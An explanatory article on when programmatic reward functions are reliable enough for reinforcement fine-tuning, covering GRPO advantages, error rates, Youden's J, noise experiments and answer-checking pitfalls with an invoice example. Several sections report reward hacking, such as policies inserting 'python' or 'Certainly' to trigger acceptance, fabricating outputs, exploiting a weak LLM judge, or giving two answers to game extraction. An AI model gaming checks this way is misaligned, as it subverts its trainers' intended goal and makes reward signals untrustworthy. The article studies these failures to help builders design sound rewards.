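# When a programmatic reward function is reliable enough for reinforcement fine-tuning

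## What a reward function does in reinforcement fine-tuning

Reinforcement fine-tuning trains a language model further after its general training. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a program scores each answer, and a training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers use the method for mathematics, programming and business tasks whose results a program can check. Research papers usually call it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

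The reward function is the program that assigns each answer a numerical score. The model being trained, called the policy, receives no other information about whether an answer was good. If the reward function scores a wrong answer highly, training makes that answer more likely, just as it would a right one. Anyone who builds a reward function therefore has to know how far its scores can be trusted.

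Supervised fine-tuning, the older and simpler method, trains the model to reproduce examples of good output. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the subject of Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), scores sampled answers, but the scores come from a reward model, a second neural network trained to predict which answers people prefer.

### The training loop

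In each training step, the language model being trained (the policy) writes a group of answers to each prompt in a batch. The answers can differ because the model picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random, according to probabilities it computes. The reward function scores every answer, and the algorithm compares each score with the average of its group. It then raises the probability of the answers above the average and lowers the probability of those below it. The next step repeats this with the slightly changed policy. OpenAI describes the same cycle in its guide for customers, where it repeats until the training data ends or the customer stops the job.

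A reward function can score millions of answers in a single training run. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question, which comes to about 5.3 million scored answers. That is too many for any team of people to read, and a scoring error that affects one answer in a hundred would have occurred about 53,000 times.

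The policy learns only from answers it generates, so the reward function cannot reinforce a correct answer that the policy never produces.

### The group-relative advantage

The algorithm behind most open work of this kind is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains an additional network, often as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and takes the average reward of the group as the expectation. For a group of G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

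$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards in the group are spread.

Suppose a reward function returns 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, and it accepts two answers in a group of eight. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each accepted answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each rejected answer gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. If it accepts only one answer, that answer's advantage is +2.65. If all eight answers score the same, every advantage is 0 because every reward equals the mean.

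| Accepted, out of 8 | Advantage of an accepted answer | Advantage of a rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none accepted | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none rejected |

These figures use the standard deviation that divides by the group size, as in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025). If two of the eight answers are accepted, dividing by seven instead gives +1.62 for each accepted answer and −0.54 for each rejected one, which changes the size of the update but not its direction.

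Under this formula, adding a constant to every score has no effect, so a prompt on which all answers earn 0.9 gives the policy no more training signal than one on which all earn 0. Rare successes count most, and a lone accepted answer gets seven times the weight of each rejected one, even if the program accepted it by mistake. How many such mistakes training can tolerate depends on the kind of mistake. When a program scores only the finished answer, GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token in it, so training on a rejected answer with one wrong figure lowers the probability of its correct parts as well as the faulty one.

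Clipping and a KL penalty also restrain the update. Clipping limits how much one batch can change the policy. Once the probability of a piece of text has moved outside a set band around its old value, in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further does not improve the objective. The KL penalty discourages the policy from drifting away from a reference model, usually a copy from before this training began. It uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) notes that many implementations set this penalty to zero, and DeepSeek gave it a weight of only 0.001. In such runs, the reward largely determines the final policy.

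### An example: reading invoices

Suppose a company wants a model that reads invoices and returns the supplier, date, total and line items as JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. One invoice comes from a German office supplier and bears the date 04.03.2026. It lists four chairs for 800 euros and two lamps for 200 euros, adds 190 euros of tax and asks for 1,190 euros. Someone has stored the correct output, the reference answer:

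```json
{
  "supplier": "Hartmann Bürobedarf GmbH",
  "date": "2026-03-04",
  "total": 1190.00,
  "line_items": [
    {"description": "Desk chair", "quantity": 4, "amount": 800.00},
    {"description": "Desk lamp", "quantity": 2, "amount": 200.00}
  ]
}
```

A reward function for this task can draw on several kinds of check:

- Exact match compares a field with the reference answer and returns 1 only if the two are identical.
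- F1 gives partial credit, here by combining the share of returned line items that are correct with the share of true line items that the model found.
- Schema validation tests whether the output is valid JSON with the required fields and data types, whatever the values are.
- Rule-based checks test conditions that a correct answer must meet, for instance that line items and tax add up to the total.
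- Unit tests run code that the model has written, and would apply here if the model wrote an extraction script.
- An LLM judge is a second language model that reads the answer and scores it.

All of these except the LLM judge are checkers, programs that test an answer by fixed rules, by comparison or by running it. Many papers call checkers "verifiers", and some of them also use that word for judges.

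A reward function often combines several checks into one number. OpenAI's *Graders* describes an example similar to the invoice one, in which the model returns a name and an email address. A fuzzy text comparison scores the name, an exact comparison scores the address, and the reward is the average of the two scores. An answer with a wrong address can still earn up to 0.5. Under GRPO, if the rest of the group scores lower, that answer has a positive advantage and becomes more likely.

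### Intended reward, false positives and false negatives

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in programmatic rewards, separates the reward the designer intends from the reward the program emits. The intended reward is the score an answer would get if someone could measure perfectly what the designer wants, and an emitted score is wrong when it differs from that. A false positive is a wrong answer that the reward function accepts, and a false negative is a right answer that it rejects.

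False positives and false negatives both occur easily in the invoice example. Suppose the policy leaves out the tax and returns 1,000 euros as the total. The line items add up to 1,000 euros, so a reward function that tests only whether they match the total accepts this wrong answer, which is a false positive. Now suppose the policy returns the right total as the text "1190.00", but the reference answer holds a number. A strict comparison rejects it, which is a false negative if the accounting software can read either form.

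The condition about the accounting software matters because the same verdict can be correct for one company and an error for another. Take an answer that gives the supplier as "Hartmann Bürobedarf", without the legal form GmbH. This is good enough for a clerk who reads the output, so rejecting it would be a false negative. But if a payment system looks up suppliers by their full registered name, the answer is useless and accepting it would be a false positive. Gupta and Joshi make a similar point about mathematics, where a correct result reached through faulty steps counts as a false positive only if the designer wanted valid reasoning. The designer has to decide what counts as an acceptable answer before anyone can measure how often the reward function errs.

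The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the reward function accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of right answers that it rejects. Suppose 20 of 100 invoice answers are right, and the reward function accepts 18 of those and 8 of the 80 wrong ones. Both error rates are 10%, but 8 of the 26 accepted answers, nearly a third, are wrong. When the policy rarely gets a task right, even a low false positive rate can make a large share of the accepted answers wrong.

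### Where the method came from

When Shao and colleagues introduced GRPO in February 2024, they took their scores from a trained reward model. Tülu 3, an openly published training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, introduced the name RLVR that November. It replaced the reward model with a programmatic check of the answer and used PPO for the updates. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports modest gains. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 42.0% to 43.7% on the harder MATH set. The 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5% on GSM8K, where it had little room to improve. The team also found that adding a reward model's scores to the checked rewards gave noisier results than the checks alone.

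DeepSeek-R1 made the approach famous in January 2025. DeepSeek trained the first version, R1-Zero, without supervised fine-tuning first. The reward added an accuracy score, from checking final answers or running code against tests, to a format score for putting the reasoning between the prescribed tags. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

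DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen them lead to reward hacking, in which a policy gains reward in a way that does not serve the intended goal. In the later R1 model, it used them for helpfulness and harmlessness, which no simple program can check. It used them only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in that training stage because it had found that longer training on those scores could cause reward hacking. DeepSeek's experience is good evidence for preferring a program where one exists. Many people also took it as evidence that programs are safe, but it supports that conclusion less strongly. Gupta and Joshi found a widespread assumption that programmatic rewards are hard to game, and their survey collects many cases in which policies gamed them.

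### Availability at the end of 2026

"Reinforcement fine-tuning" is mainly the name companies use to sell the method. OpenAI opened an alpha programme in December 2024, and Microsoft announced support the following May, as reported in Techzine's *Microsoft expands fine-tuning capabilities in Azure AI Foundry*. OpenAI has since closed its fine-tuning service to new organisations, on 7 May 2026, and will accept no new jobs from anyone from 6 January 2027. It is also retiring its graders, the ready-made scoring components, along with the services that use them. Its guide offers the method only for o4-mini, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* scheduled that model's shutdown for 23 October 2026, so customers who still have access have no documented model left to train this way.

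Fireworks AI, which hosts open models, has also stopped taking new jobs for its managed service and sends customers to its Training API. According to the company's *Own your intelligence*, customers write the training loop and the reward in Python, and Fireworks AI runs the hardware. The main recipe in its *Cookbook* is a version of GRPO that the company labels experimental. Customers who move to the Training API gain control over the whole training loop but also have to find more of its faults themselves.

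Microsoft and Amazon still document managed services for reinforcement fine-tuning. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* lists text comparisons, models, custom Python code and combinations of these as graders. The service automatically pauses a job when its cost reaches $5,000. Microsoft made reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 generally available in May 2026, though with restricted access. Microsoft's retirement schedule ends o4-mini training for new customers on 16 October 2026 and lets existing customers continue until at least 16 April 2027.

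Amazon added reinforcement fine-tuning to its Bedrock service in December 2025, at first for one model, Nova 2 Lite. The 66% in the title of the launch notice, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning delivering 66% accuracy gains* (2025), is an average improvement over the base models. It is a vendor's figure and a poor guide to results on any particular task. Customers supply the reward either as their own code or as instructions to a judge model, according to AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*. Amazon's other service, SageMaker AI, offers these as separate products. In AWS's *RFT*, the name RLVR applies only to rewards that code computes, while RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, applies to rewards from an LLM judge. SageMaker AI's settings include the clipping range, the weight of the KL penalty and the group size,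 which can be up to 32 answers per prompt.

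## How much error in the reward training can tolerate

Training can succeed with a reward function that often errs at random, yet fail because of a few errors that the policy learns to trigger. Errors are random if every right answer has the same chance of being rejected and every wrong answer has the same chance of being accepted, whatever the question or the wording. Errors are systematic if they depend on some other property of the question or the answer, as when a date check rejects every correct date in German notation. Only systematic errors give the policy a property it can learn to produce or avoid.

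### J, a measure of how well a reward separates right from wrong

For random errors, a single number predicts whether training will work. It is Youden's index, J, which William Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests:

$$J = 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}$$

FPR is the false positive rate and FNR is the false negative rate, so J is the share of right answers that the reward function accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A perfect reward function has a J of 1. A coin toss has a J of 0. A program that rejects everything also has a J of 0, even though it judges 90% of answers correctly when 90% of them are wrong. J is negative if the reward function accepts a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones.

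Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how J enters GRPO. Take one prompt, and let p be the probability that the policy answers it wrongly. The reward is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. Right answers make up a share 1 − p of the total and earn 1 − FNR on average, while wrong answers earn FPR on average. The mean reward q is therefore

$$q = (1-p)(1-\text{FNR}) + p\,\text{FPR} = 1 - \text{FNR} - Jp$$

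A reward that is always 0 or 1 has the standard deviation

$$\sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

The average reward of a right answer, 1 − FNR, exceeds q by Jp, and that of a wrong answer, FPR, falls short of q by J(1 − p). Dividing both differences by σ, as GRPO does, gives the expected advantages

$$E[A \mid \text{right}] = \frac{Jp}{\sigma}, \qquad E[A \mid \text{wrong}] = -\frac{J(1-p)}{\sigma}$$

and the gap between them is J/σ.

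To get from this gap to the speed of learning, write p in terms of its log-odds z, so that p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). An average GRPO step changes z by −η p(1 − p) J/σ, where η is the learning rate. A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, which gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether the probability of a wrong answer rises or falls. It falls towards zero if J is positive, rises towards one if J is negative, and changes only by chance if J is zero. Learning is slow when the policy is almost always right or almost always wrong, because p²(1 − p)² is then close to zero.

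The derivation assumes large groups and small steps. It also assumes that all wrong answers to a prompt are equally likely to be accepted, which is not true when errors are systematic.

### Two worked cases

Gupta and Joshi cite error rates that Cai and colleagues measured on MATH-500, a test of 500 mathematics problems. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of the right ones, so its J was 1 − 0 − 0.104, or about 0.90. An LLM judge accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the right ones, which gives a J of about 0.50. The formula then yields these gaps between the expected advantages of right and wrong answers:

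| Share of the policy's answers that are right | Perfect reward | Rule-based checker, J = 0.90 | LLM judge, J = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.80 | 1.02 |
| 10% | 3.33 | 3.14 | 1.03 |

When only 10% of the policy's answers are right, 78% of the answers the judge accepts are wrong. Training still moves in the right direction if the errors are random, because the judge is two and a half times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one. However, Rad and colleagues estimate that training with a J of 0.5 needs about twice as many steps as training with a perfect reward. The table supports that estimate for a policy that is right half the time. When the policy is right only 10% of the time, the gap is less than a third of the gap with a perfect reward, because the judge's false positives raise the standard deviation that GRPO divides by.

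### Experiments with random errors

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction on Python programming tasks. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with GRPO on 10,239 problems, using eight answers per problem and no KL penalty. They graded each program with unit tests, then flipped verdicts at random to reach chosen error rates. Each setting ran five times for 1,410 steps. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on the first attempt.

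| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The results closely follow the sign of J. Even a slightly negative J destroyed almost all of the model's ability on the task. The theory also predicts that when J is positive, noise only slows training, and every run eventually reaches the same accuracy. These runs were too short to test that, and the noisier ones ended with lower accuracy.

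At a J of 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives. The formula for the gap explains this for a policy that starts out weak. With 12.8% of answers right, the gap is 1.56 if all the errors are false negatives and 0.68 if they are all false positives. Once the policy is right more than half the time, the gap is larger with false positives. False positives should therefore be the greater concern when the policy rarely succeeds, but false negatives may do more damage when it usually succeeds. Rad and colleagues instead attribute the result to how fast the remaining error shrinks late in training, but by those rates it shrinks faster when the reward function has no false negatives, which would make false negatives the more damaging error.

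Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reported the best-known case of tolerance in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems using PPO without a KL penalty. They reversed the reward for every answer to a randomly chosen share of the questions, so that wrong answers earned 1 and right answers earned 0. With rewards reversed on 40% of questions, where J is 0.2, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with a peak of 75.85% when no rewards were reversed. Training failed at 50%, where J is zero.

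Another experiment in the same paper makes this result less reassuring. Lv and colleagues rewarded the model only for using 40 phrases such as "First I need to", without checking its answers. Accuracy still peaked at 70.21%, though it later declined as the model's reasoning grew so long that it ran out of space before answering. Most of the improvement on this test evidently required no information about which answers were right. Qwen2.5-7B could already do much of the mathematics and needed to learn a way of working that used this ability. A company that wants its policy to learn something new, such as an unfamiliar invoice layout, cannot count on the same tolerance for error. Llama-3.1-8B, which started out weaker at mathematics, tolerated reversed rewards much less well, and according to Gupta and Joshi its training collapsed when 30% were reversed.

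### Errors that affect a whole group

Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards of whole questions because they expected errors in single answers to do little harm. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found signs of the opposite. They trained two models with GRPO on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems with three unit tests each, and rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed. They flipped 10% of the test results in four ways. The table gives the average reward, scored without errors, on 90 held-out problems at the end of training.

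| What each error flips | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All test results for the whole group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test's results for the whole group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All test results for one answer | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| One test result for one answer | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Reward errors on single answers lowered scores by 2.0 to 4.9 points, while errors that reversed every reward in a group had almost no effect. Most of these settings were run only once or twice, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but there is a mathematical reason to expect one. If an error turns every reward r in a group into 1 − r, every advantage keeps its size and changes its sign. When this happens with probability e, the average advantage is 1 − 2e times the correct one, so if e is 10%, the average advantage is still 80% of its correct value.

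Errors in scoring individual answers change how the answers in a group compare. Suppose all eight answers to a prompt are wrong. If the reward function wrongly accepts all of them, the policy learns nothing from the group. If it wrongly accepts only one, that answer gets the highest advantage possible in a group of eight. If each answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrongly accepted, the reward function accepts some but not all of the answers in 57% of such groups.

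Plesner and colleagues also varied how often they reversed whole groups for Qwen3 8B. Up to 20%, the average of two late evaluations stayed within 1 point of the error-free result, and at 30% it was 2 points lower. From 40% it fell substantially. The differences up to 30% are smaller than the uncertainty, since the 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The experiment also used new random errors each time a problem came up, so a problem scored wrongly in one pass could be scored correctly in the next, whereas real reward functions usually make the same errors each time.

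When Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with LLM judges, judge size made a large difference. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model peaked at 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then declined to 0.652, while the reward from the judge kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the correct answers. The researchers ran each setting once and did not identify the cause, but a policy that had learned to exploit the judge's errors would produce this pattern of rising reward and falling quality.

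### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of systematic errors using sums of decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can score these sums perfectly, so the researchers could add errors of their own design. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for up to 500 steps, with four answers per problem and new problems at every step. Both models initially answered about 20% of problems correctly. The table shows the percentage of 500 new problems that each model solved per attempt after training.

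| Error added to the reward function | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers that contain a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
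| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Egashira and colleagues distinguish three outcomes. In a delay, the policy learns more slowly but ends near the error-free result. In a plateau, it improves but stops too early. In a collapse, it gets worse, sometimes until almost no answer is right. Random errors mostly caused delays, but when the reward function rejected half of OLMo3-7B's right answers, the model still finished 13.5 points below the error-free result.

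Systematic false negatives also delayed learning without preventing it, because the policy could learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, the reward function rejected every answer that a language detector classified as English, so nearly all right answers failed at first. Qwen3-1.7B then learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo3-7B learned to insert repeated English words that confused the detector. Both went on to learn the arithmetic. A policy can adapt this way only if the reward function accepts some form of the right answer. If it rejects every answer to a certain type of invoice, the policy can learn nothing from those invoices.

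Systematic false positives caused the plateaus and collapses. With the 10% tolerance, almost every answer earned a reward by about step 50, and learning stopped because equal rewards give no advantage. With "Certainly", the policy put the word in front of mostly correct reasoning, and learning again stopped once nearly every answer passed. With "python", the policy wrote something that looked like Python code and made up the output. For the sum above, it answered −33.0534 when the right answer was 79.637.

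A high J at the start does not protect against this, because J is an average over the answers the policy gives at one moment, and training changes those answers. Suppose 1 answer in 100 contains "python" and is wrong, and 20% of the other 99 are right. The reward function then accepts only 1.25% of the wrong answers, so its J is about 0.99. But an answer containing "python" always gets a reward of 1, while an attempt to calculate the sum gets 0.2 on average. The expected advantage is +1.95 for writing "python" and −0.02 for calculating. Training therefore makes the word more common, which raises the false positive rate, and the J measured at the start no longer applies.

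To explain why some words caused a plateau and others a collapse, Egashira and colleagues defined the conditional advantage of a trigger t, the property that makes the reward function accept an answer:

$$C(t) = E[A^{*} \mid \text{answer contains } t]$$

Here A* is the advantage an answer would get from a perfect reward function, and C(t) is the average of A* over the answers that contain the trigger. C(t) is positive if answers with the trigger are better than average and negative if they are worse.

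The researchers then trained 51 models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. When the trigger was "reason step by", which comes from the prompt, the model repeated the prompt over and over, and its accuracy fell to 2%. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage, such as "let me verify", did little harm because the model used them less and less. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus, whether they were common, such as "to the result", or rare and spread along with the correct reasoning.

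To exploit the trigger, the policy must also produce it during training and be rewarded for it often enough. When the reward function accepted "python" only half the time, the policy did not exploit it, and training was close to normal. An instruction-tuned model, one already trained to follow requests, never wrote "python" during training, so it was never rewarded for doing so.

In the invoice task, a builder might apply a similar 10% tolerance and accept any total close to the correct 1,190 euros. Egashira and colleagues found that a one-sided tolerance can be worse than a symmetric one. They halved the accepted range, keeping only the values above the right answer or only those below it. This removed some false positives and lowered the initial error rate, but both models ended with worse results, especially OLMo3-7B. This is probably because a one-sided range rewards errors in one direction.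 If a reward function accepts totals up to 10% too low but none that are too high, a policy with an uncertain estimate of the total earns more reward by answering low.

Scoring some steps with a perfect reward function helped, but how often it was needed depended on the error. For triggers that caused a plateau, using it in one step out of ten was enough to turn the plateau into a delay. Preventing the "python" collapse required it in every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The flawed reward function accepted nearly everything by that point, so the policy was learning almost entirely from the other steps. In practice, the perfect reward function would be a trusted check such as expert review, which few teams can afford for half of all training steps.

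The experiment used a simple task and errors that the researchers designed. Within those limits, the pattern held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter model.

### Errors tied to particular questions

A wrong reference answer causes a different kind of systematic error. Suppose someone forgot the tax and stored 1,000 euros as the total of the example invoice. The reward function then rejects the right total every time, so the false negative rate for this invoice is 100%. If the policy sometimes makes the same mistake, the reward function accepts the wrong total, and J for this invoice is negative even if J for the whole dataset is high.

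Zhu and Kang (2026) measured the harm from incorrect training data in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Rulin Shao and colleagues had reported that a model trained entirely on wrong reference answers came within 5% of one trained on correct answers. Their wrong answers were mistakes made by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model they trained. Zhu and Kang rechecked these answers using GPT-5 Pro, a mathematical comparison program, an LLM judge and manual inspection. They removed 16.4% of them, mostly because the answers were in fact correct. Some problems had several correct answers, and in other cases the original check had missed an equivalent form.

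Training on the remaining 12,769 problems with only wrong references gave a MATH-500 accuracy 9.0 points lower than training with correct ones. Averaged over several mathematics tests, the gap grew from 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong to 9.8 points when all were. Even with all references wrong, the model's first-attempt accuracy improved on its starting point, but a reward for merely putting an answer in the required box did about as well. The wrong references had taught the model the expected format, but when allowed several attempts per problem, it solved fewer problems than before training.

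Real data can contain many such errors. Zhu and Kang examined 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and found that 372 (62%) needed correction. Five models trained on the original examples scored 5 to 12% lower than the same models trained on the corrected ones. Methods that adjust the reward for known error rates did not help much with wrong reference answers in mathematics, because they assume that errors are random.

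Errors can also cluster by question even when the references are correct. Gupta and Joshi report that Xin found an intraclass correlation of 0.53 in the failures of rule-based checkers on eight answers to the same prompt, so about half of the variation in errors was between prompts rather than between answers to one prompt. Some of the variation between prompts may reflect how hard they are.

With a correlation of 0.53, eight answers to one prompt give about as much information about the error rate as 1.7 answers to unrelated prompts. A test on 800 answers to 100 prompts therefore gives about as much information as 170 independent answers, and the resulting estimate of J is much less certain than it appears. J is also an average, so a value of 0.90 may mean that the reward function errs occasionally on all invoices, or that it works perfectly on 90% of them and gives no usable signal on the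 other 10%. In the second case, longer training will not improve the model on that 10%.

### Why some studies find noise harmless and others destructive

Gupta and Joshi argue that the harm depends less on how often a reward function errs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce its errors. This would explain most of the apparent contradictions between studies. The studies that found high tolerance reversed rewards at random, whereas Zhu and Kang used wrong references that matched the model's own mistakes. Systematic errors that the policy cannot exploit tend to do limited or gradual damage. In one study in the survey, incomplete unit tests raised the training reward without changing accuracy on new problems.

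A reward function's J must therefore be well above zero on the policy's own answers for each important type of input, and the function must have no false positives that the policy can exploit. A builder can estimate J from a sample of answers with trusted labels. Exploitable false positives are harder to rule out, because the policy may rarely produce them before training.

Random errors in the reward slow learning, so a job that stops after a fixed number of steps ends with lower accuracy. More compute can make up for this, but only if the errors are random and nothing else limits the policy.

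With a KL penalty, errors in the reward limit how much the policy can improve. In the analysis by Rad and colleagues, the reward moves the policy towards right answers while the penalty pulls it back towards the reference model, and training settles where the two balance. Suppose 80% of the reference model's answers are wrong, and the penalty is weak enough for a perfect reward to reduce this to 20%. With the same penalty, their equation gives about 25% for the rule-based checker with a J of 0.90 and about 41% for the LLM judge with a J of 0.50. Training for longer would not lower either figure. This may partly explain why El Mansouri and colleagues, whose study the survey also covers, lost between 0.2 and 30.7 points to random errors. They used a KL penalty and a fixed number of passes through the data. They also trained without clipping, and restoring it recovered about 6 points in a short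 test.

How much the model matters remains disputed. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes an experiment much like Zhu and Kang's, with each chosen reference replaced by the model's most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on new problems when nearly all references were wrong, while Llama models earned high rewards in training but did worse on new problems. The researchers used their own checker to decide which answers were wrong, so some replacements may have been right, as in the data Zhu and Kang corrected.

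Studies also disagree about rewards that carry no information. According to Gupta and Joshi, random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) notes that such gains do not carry over to Llama or OLMo models. One explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reproduce the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) instead relates tolerance of bad rewards to how well the model already handles the task. Llama-3.1-8B did not benefit from bad rewards in mathematics but did on some simpler logic tasks, and Qwen2.5-7B did not benefit on difficult logic tasks. Other researchers attribute the gains to clipping, which can strengthen habits the model already has.

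Researchers also disagree about whether to minimise false positives first or to maximise J. Plesner and colleagues' study of whole-group errors cannot settle this, because swapping the false positive and false negative rates doesn't change the training signal in that design. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy use a Qwen model, and most of the tasks are mathematical. A company that trains another model to read invoices has little direct evidence of how much reward error its policy would tolerate.

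## Exact match and other comparisons with a reference answer

If the reference answer is correct, exact match almost never accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects right answers that the policy writes differently. Most checkers therefore extract the final answer from the output, normalise it by removing differences that do not matter, and compare it with the reference as text, a number or a formula. Each step can introduce errors, which are systematic because the program repeats them on every similar answer.

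### Extracting the answer

A model may write thousands of words of reasoning before its final answer, so the checker usually finds the answer by looking for a marker, such as the words "Final answer:" or, in mathematics, LaTeX's `\boxed` command. If the model uses a different marker, the checker finds no answer and scores the response as wrong, even if it is correct.

The blog post *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) gives an extreme example. The prompt required Qwen3-8B to end with a line beginning "Answer:", but the model often only put its answer in a box, as it had learned to do in earlier training. A scorer that checked for the "Answer:" line marked 18.55% of its 4,000 MATH-500 answers correct. On the same answers, checking for boxed answers as well raised the figure to 78.15%, and comparing formulas instead of text, with the open-source checker Math-Verify, raised it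 to 96.35%.

Training can also change the format of a model's answers. After further training to shorten its reasoning, the same model used the "Answer:" line far more often. Its score rose from 18.55% to 84.97% with the first scorer but fell from 96.35% to 93.00% with Math-Verify. A team using only the first scorer would have seen a 66-point gain even though the model had not become better at mathematics. The Math-Verify score fell mainly because the tool could not find some unboxed answers, and a second search for the "Answer:" line brought the score back to 96.2%.

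However, a second search can create false positives. If the checker gives credit when either of two extracted answers is right, the policy can give two different answers and earn the reward if one matches. Extracting a single answer by a fixed rule, such as taking the last one, is safer.

The invoice model returns JSON, which is easier to find. *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents* (Hemmer, Coustaty and colleagues, 2025) extracts only the text between the first and last braces, because models often put explanations or backticks around their JSON. This fails if the policy writes a draft and then a corrected version, because the extracted text then contains two objects and is not valid JSON.

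### Normalising the answer

Normalisation converts the answer and the reference to a common form, for example by making all letters lower-case or removing spaces at the start and end. *From Recognition to Reasoning* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) uses GRPO to train models on images of receipts and invoices. Its reward function applies both of these steps before comparing dates and tax numbers.

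Every normalisation rule assumes that some difference does not matter, and the assumption can be false. The example invoice is dated 04.03.2026, which means 4 March in Germany, but a program using the American convention reads it as 3 April. A German invoice prints the total as 1.190,00, and a program that treats the period as a decimal point may read 1.19. Deleting all periods and commas avoids that mistake but creates another. Both 1190.00 and 11900.0 become 119000, so the checker accepts a total ten times too high. If the program deletes currency symbols, 1,190 dollars matches 1,190 euros unless the output records the currency in another field.

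Supplier names raise similar problems. A computer can store the "ü" in "Bürobedarf" as one character or as a "u" followed by a separate mark. The two look the same on screen but fail an exact comparison, so it is safe to convert both to the same representation first. Deleting the legal form is riskier, since Hartmann Bürobedarf GmbH and Hartmann Bürobedarf AG could be different companies.

### Comparing text, numbers and formulas

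A text comparison rejects 0.5 when the reference is 1/2, but a numeric comparison accepts it because the values are equal. A symbolic comparison uses an algebra program to test whether two expressions are equal, so it also accepts 2√2 for √8 and x² − 2x + 1 for (x − 1)². The checker in *Omni-R1* (2026) tries the more reliable comparisons first. It compares the answers as numbers if both are numeric, then as formulas, and as free text only if neither applies.

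Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) shows how much a weak comparison can distort results. The original scorer for the company's public ranking of language models rejected 0.333333 as a match for 1/3 and could not read "100%". When Hugging Face rescored all 3,751 models with Math-Verify, the models were credited with an average of 61 more correct answers out of 1,324 problems. The scores of DeepSeek models nearly tripled because the old scorer could not read their boxed answers.

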